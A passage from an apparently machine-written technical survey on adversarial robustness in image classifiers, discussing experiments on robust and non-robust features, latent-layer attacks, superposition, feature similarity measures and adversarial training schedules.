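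If this is right, the failure shows that choosing the training pictures doesn't determine the features a network learns, and it doesn't count against the claim that a network with robust features will be robust. The rebuilding procedure matches the robust network's features only at the stored pictures, but stability depends on how the features respond to nearby pictures. A new network can agree with the robust one on every stored picture and still respond very differently to small changes.

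The design is also circular, which better attacks can't fix. It defines "robust features" as the inputs to the last layer of an adversarially trained network. That network fails on 29% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, so some of its features may be fragile too. Because adversarial training produced these features, the experiment can't show whether a network could become robust without them. It also doesn't test the existence, internal or learned readings, because every classifier in it learns its features and nobody checks whether a robust one could have had unstable features.

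Removing every robustly useful feature from the data and then training for robustness would not test whether robust classification requires learning robust feature maps. Training would be certain to fail, because the label predicted by any reasonably robust classifier is itself a robustly useful feature. An informative experiment would have to remove particular features and check whether robust training can still produce a robust classifier.

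### What relying on robust features costs in medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, extended this work to five small-image datasets from the MedMNIST collection. They first repeated the mislabelling experiment with random targets and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Networks trained on the resulting data reached a balanced accuracy (which gives every class equal weight) of 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Because the targets were random, some of this accuracy may come from leakage of the kind that Goh found.

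Mouton and colleagues trained networks with TRADES to make them rely mainly on robust features. These robust networks were 2 to 12 points less accurate than standard ones on unaltered images. Accuracy fell most on tissue slides, from 88.6% to 76.1%, and retinal scans, from 82.9% to 72.6%. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the robust networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, while the standard ones kept almost none.

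Mouton and colleagues attribute the 12-point loss in accuracy to the missing non-robust features. Their absence probably explains part of the loss, but adversarial training also changes how much data a network needs to generalise, so the loss does not show how much those features alone contribute to accuracy.

The robust networks did better on four of the five datasets, all but the pneumonia one, when the test pictures had blur, noise, changed contrast or similar defects. Average accuracy on such pictures rose from 24.9% to 45.8% for tissue slides and from 27.7% to 60.9% for retinal scans.

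## Measurements of features inside trained networks

A network trained on images rebuilt from robust features can still be fragile, so the training data don't show which features a robust network contains. Finding out requires measurements inside the network, which are relevant to both the internal reading and the training reading.

### Different pictures with the same features

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested whether one can recover a picture from its features. They trained ResNet-50 networks on Restricted ImageNet, some in the standard way and some against ℓ2 attacks. Then they took a source picture x₁ and a target picture x₂, and used gradient descent, starting at x₁, to minimise

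$$\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_2)\|_2,$$

where φ is everything before the last layer.

When a source picture is changed to match a target picture's features in a standard network, the result has almost the same features as the target but still looks like the source. In an adversarially trained network, the result looks like the target, even when the search starts from random noise or the target belongs to a class that was not in the training data. Raising a single feature as far as possible adds recognisable patterns such as stripes or red limbs in the robust network, but mostly produces patterns that people can't interpret in the standard one.

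Engstrom and colleagues repeated the search with a limit on how far the picture could move from the source. The standard network's features came close to the target's while the picture barely changed. The robust network's features stayed far from the target's until the limit was much larger than the radius used in training.

Part of this follows from robustness itself. Where the network withstands attack, no perturbation within the training radius can produce the features of a correctly labelled image from another class. But the features also remain hard to match well beyond that radius, which robustness within it does not imply.

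The test checks whether the features can be made to match those of one particular target, so it doesn't measure how far they can move in other directions. The two sine-wave features from the earlier example would pass because only the target itself has exactly the same features, yet an attacker can move both of them a long way. Inversion is therefore good evidence that adversarial training changes what the features respond to, but much weaker evidence that a robust classifier needs stable features.

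### How far the features move

*Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2019) measures how much a network's features change when an image is attacked. The measure is the average absolute change in each feature between the original and attacked images, averaged over the features in each layer and then over all layers before the last. In a small network for MNIST and a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adversarial training reduced the average change but left the middle layers vulnerable. Removing the most vulnerable features and penalising feature changes during training reduced the average further and raised robust accuracy.

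This measure depends on the scale of the features, which can change without affecting any prediction. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) normalised each feature before measuring its squared change. Training against a single-step attack made the features more stable, but the networks were only slightly more resistant to PGD. The distortion tended to grow from layer to layer.

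Another approach compares whole sets of features. For many pictures, put the original features in the rows of a matrix X and the attacked features in the rows of Y, and subtract each column's mean. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is in its linear form

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\;\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F},$$

where the subscript F means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

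In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) computed centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity, for every pair of layers in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained the networks with ordinary supervised learning, contrastive learning without labels, or contrastive learning with labels. With all three methods, the features of original and attacked images differed clearly after standard training and were very similar after adversarial training. Networks in which these features were more similar near the final layers were also more robust.

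But CKA can't detect an attack that shifts every picture's features by the same vector. Subtracting the mean removes the shift, so CKA is exactly 1 however long the vector is. Ghofrani and colleagues also concluded that adversarial training leads different networks towards a universal set of features. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that this trend doesn't hold in general, because similarity between networks did not consistently rise with robustness on ordinary images.

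The relevant measure for the internal reading is the failure probability at a stated tolerance, which averages over images don't provide. The closest measurement is Nern and colleagues' comparison between feature movement and the distance to the nearest class boundary.

### Attacking a middle layer directly

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) split an adversarially trained network at a middle layer and attacked the second half on its own. For each test picture, they recorded the largest change that an ordinary attack on the picture caused in any single feature at that layer, then averaged these maxima. They then let a PGD attack change every feature there by up to an amount proportional to that average.

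The later layers were less accurate under this attack than the whole network was under an attack on the input image. Accuracy fell with depth, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers. This weakness appeared on every dataset tested. So a network can have a robust output even if a modest change to the features in its middle layers is enough to alter the label.

A layer that is vulnerable to direct attacks on its features does not necessarily have unstable features, because an attacker who can only change the picture may be unable to produce the same feature changes. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features, and an attack on the picture moves one of them by 0.5 and the rest by 0.01, so the feature vector moves an ℓ2 distance of 0.59. An attack on the layer that may move every feature by 0.5 can move the vector 15.8, about 27 times as far.

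Kumari and colleagues' own results suggest that many of the harmful changes cannot be produced by any image within the allowed radius. Their attack finds a damaging change at a middle layer, then searches for an image within that radius that causes it. On CIFAR-10 this left 47.46% accuracy, while ordinary 10-step PGD left 47.41%. On MNIST it was slightly stronger than 100-step PGD, leaving 90.78% accuracy instead of 92.52%.

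They also estimated how sensitive each part of the network is to small changes. Adversarial training made the whole network less sensitive, but the later layers taken alone showed no such pattern. Either the early layers shrink the perturbation, or it reaches the later layers in directions they mostly ignore. The internal reading fits the first possibility better, but this measurement doesn't show which is correct.

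Making the later layers robust improves accuracy under attack. Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially trained network for two epochs against simultaneous attacks on the image and a middle layer. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 53.04%, compared with 46.19% after the same amount of ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Adding random noise at the middle layer gave 46.41%, so the gain came from the worst-case changes. The true figures may be lower, because AutoAttack, a stronger attack, was not released until a year later.

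An attack on one layer doesn't necessarily work on the others. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) trained a separate linear head at each layer of a fixed network. Attacking one head reduced its accuracy to zero, but the heads at other layers kept some of theirs. The paper built a defence on this effect, but tailored attacks later removed most of its robustness. Evidently, attacking many layers at once can overcome most of the disagreement between them.

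### Fragile units that respond to parts of robust patterns

Both inversion and the movement tests treat a feature as one thing that is either stable or not. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, asked whether the fragile features of a standard network respond to statistical artefacts unrelated to the visible object, or to small pieces of the patterns that robust features capture, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Springer and colleagues call the second case entanglement.

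Their experiment combines the two datasets of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on the mislabelled adversarial examples and tested them on pictures rebuilt from a robust network's features. If the fragile features responded to unrelated artefacts, accuracy should be no better than guessing.

One version used random target classes, and the other used a fixed rearrangement of the classes to control for the leakage that Goh measured. The table gives percentage accuracy on the rebuilt test images.

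| Training radius of the robust network (ℓ2) | CIFAR-10, random targets | CIFAR-10, rearranged classes | ImageNet-9, random targets | ImageNet-9, rearranged classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22.1 | 12.8 | 24.6 | 21.8 |
| 0.5 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 24.4 |
| 1 | 21.4 | 13.2 | 31.4 | 23.7 |

On CIFAR-10, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The controlled figures are 3 or 4 points higher, which is a small effect but more than chance variation in 10,000 test images would explain. Springer and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound, because the robust features point to the wrong class and reduce accuracy.

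The ImageNet-9 figures look stronger against their guessing rate of 11%, but a network biased towards "dog" could beat that rate without any entanglement unless Springer and colleagues balanced the test set. In the grouping that Engstrom and colleagues list for the same nine categories, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs.

Entanglement fits the idea that networks trained on the "robust" dataset learn only pieces of its robust features. It also suggests that adversarial training could make units depend on more of a pattern at once, so that altering one small piece no longer matters, and may not have to find new patterns in the data. This is closer to Allen-Zhu and Li's purification than to a choice between two separate kinds of feature.

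### More features than dimensions

Superposition is one explanation of how networks store fragile features. A layer with 20 units can fit only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent 100 features if their directions overlap. This works well when few features are active at the same time, because the overlaps then cause little interference.

An attacker can make the interference add up. In 20 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 0.22. If 100 such features share the layer, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget r can move one of them by r by changing it directly. By spreading the same budget over the other 99, the attacker can move it by about 0.22 × √99 × r, or 2.2r. (This ignores the ReLU and any bias that suppresses weak signals.)

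*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced this model and found that vulnerability to attack closely followed the number of features per dimension. It made only tentative claims about how much superposition explains adversarial examples in real networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) went further, arguing that superposition may be the main cause.

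One toy network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them with a ReLU layer. Varying how often features are active produced 30 networks with different amounts of superposition, and each was attacked with perturbations of 10% of the average input length. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dropped when features shared a dimension in opposite pairs. This is probably because activating one feature in a pair pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero.

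Adversarially training the toy networks lowered the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one. Robust networks were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of features seems to matter as well as their number.

Nobody can count a real network's features directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations using a few active features from a long learned list. They applied these to ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features, reconstruction was better for the more robust networks, as expected if they had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other explanation, but adversarial training might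 also confine a layer's activations to fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if no features overlapped.

They also counted active autoencoder features before and during attacks. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, the average rose from 126 on unaltered images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. In the first layer, PGD raised the average from 36 to 40. So PGD, the stronger attack, activates many extra features deep in the network, but this doesn't establish that interference between them caused the wrong label.

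*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) uses the same toy network to find out which features adversarial training removes. The data have 30 strong features (values up to 6), which stand for robust ones, and 70 weak features (values up to 0.2), which stand for non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings tested, where each feature was active on between 10% and 22% of inputs. At the two lowest of these rates, the standard network kept all 100 features, so adversarial training must have caused the loss there.

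The exact match is less surprising given the size of the attack. Its radius is 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1 for these data, which is about five times the largest value a weak feature can have. An attacker can therefore overwrite any weak feature completely, and no arrangement of the hidden units could protect it. In a separate test where all the features had the same strength, adversarial training still dropped more features than standard training, and the ones it dropped tended to interfere more with the others.

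These toy networks also can't be used to test the internal reading. Their task is to reconstruct the features, so a stable output and stable features are the same thing. A classifier's output can stay stable while some of its features change, because its head can be insensitive to those features.

### A new head on frozen robust features

Freezing a network's feature map and training a new head on it comes closer to a causal test. If the new classifier is robust without adversarial training of the head, the robustness must come largely from the features.

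Ghofrani and colleagues compared three procedures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each starting with an adversarially trained encoder. They froze the encoder and trained a linear head in the standard way, froze it and trained the head adversarially, or continued adversarial training of the encoder and head together. They tested the resulting classifiers with 20-step PGD attacks in the ℓ∞ distance.

A standard head on frozen features was almost as robust as the fully trained network when the encoder had been trained with labels. With contrastive encoders, which were trained without labels, continuing to train the whole network greatly improved robustness. The labels may matter because training without them does not specifically push an encoder to stabilise the directions that separate the classes.

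Zhu and colleagues' experiment suggests the same conclusion, since their adversarially trained head was about twice as robust on features trained to withstand attack as on standard ones.

This supports the view that adversarial training puts most of the robustness in the feature map. It doesn't show that the map must be robust, since a different kind of head might still classify robustly from non-robust features.

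Another way to divide the network is by which layers adversarial training may update. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) did this with the four blocks of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Updating only the last two blocks led to robust overfitting, in which performance under attack keeps improving on training images but declines on test images. Updating only the first two or only the middle two blocks worked better. On this evidence, robustness that generalises depends on changing fairly early features, and later layers can't easily compensate if those features stay fixed.

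### Keeping only the more robust directions

One can also leave the feature map alone and stop the head from using its fragile directions. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, do this after training, at no extra cost when the network runs. They find the main directions of variation in the last-layer features, uᵢ, with λᵢ for the amount of variation along each. If β_c is the head's weight vector for class c, the direction's score for that class is

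$$s_c(u_i)=\lambda_i\,(\beta_c^{\mathsf T}u_i)^2.$$

They keep the highest-scoring directions for each class and remove the rest from the head's weights. The table shows the effect on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, under 40-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.28%, 88.53% | 1.02%, 4.35% |
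| Standard, on the "robust" dataset | 78.69%, 78.75% | 1.30%, 7.01% |
| Adversarial | 83.53%, 83.22% | 42.20%, 43.29% |
| TRADES | 81.22%, 80.68% | 51.93%, 53.50% |

The projection raised a larger RobustBench network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.53% to 60.72%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

Even with the right directions selected, the standard network failed on more than 95% of pictures. This is important evidence for the training reading, because selecting those directions should have made the network robust if it already contained enough robust features and the head merely used the wrong ones. Tsilivis and Kempe's tangent-kernel experiments had a similar result.

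However, the score is a poor detector of robust directions. It increases with how much a direction varies and how heavily the head uses it, but does not take attacks into account. Singh and colleagues derive it from a lower bound on robustness in which the penalty for attacks is the same whichever directions are kept, so the ranking reflects only usefulness. Selecting directions by how far each moves under attack might work better.

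The PGD figures are also imprecise, so a difference of one or two points in the table means little. When Singh and colleagues made adversarial examples for the projected version of the adversarially trained network and gave them to the original, the original's accuracy fell to 34.80%. A direct PGD attack lowered it only to 42.20%, so PGD missed many adversarial examples for the original network.

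### Standard training first, adversarial training afterwards

If adversarial training mostly adapts features that standard training has already found, a network should become robust soon after it switches from standard to adversarial training. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 100 epochs of adversarial training with 20 epochs of standard training followed by 80 of adversarial training.

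Robust accuracy was near zero at the switch and rose steeply over the next five epochs. Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was almost the same for the two networks, 36.21% with the mixed schedule and 36.23% with adversarial training throughout. The mixed schedule had higher ordinary accuracy, 72.97% against 70.16%, and took about 17% less time. Results were similar with TRADES and two other variants of adversarial training, where the mixed schedule was 0.6 to 2.3 points more robust under AutoAttack.

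The quick rise fits the accounts in which adversarial training cleans up or recombines existing features. But Wang and colleagues didn't measure how much the features changed, so the network may instead have replaced them quickly. In a separate comparison of schedules, robust accuracy fell when the adversarial phase was too short. It was 40.1% with adversarial training throughout and stayed at that level with up to 30% standard training, but dropped to 36.8% when adversarial training made up half of the schedule and 35.1% when it made up 40%.
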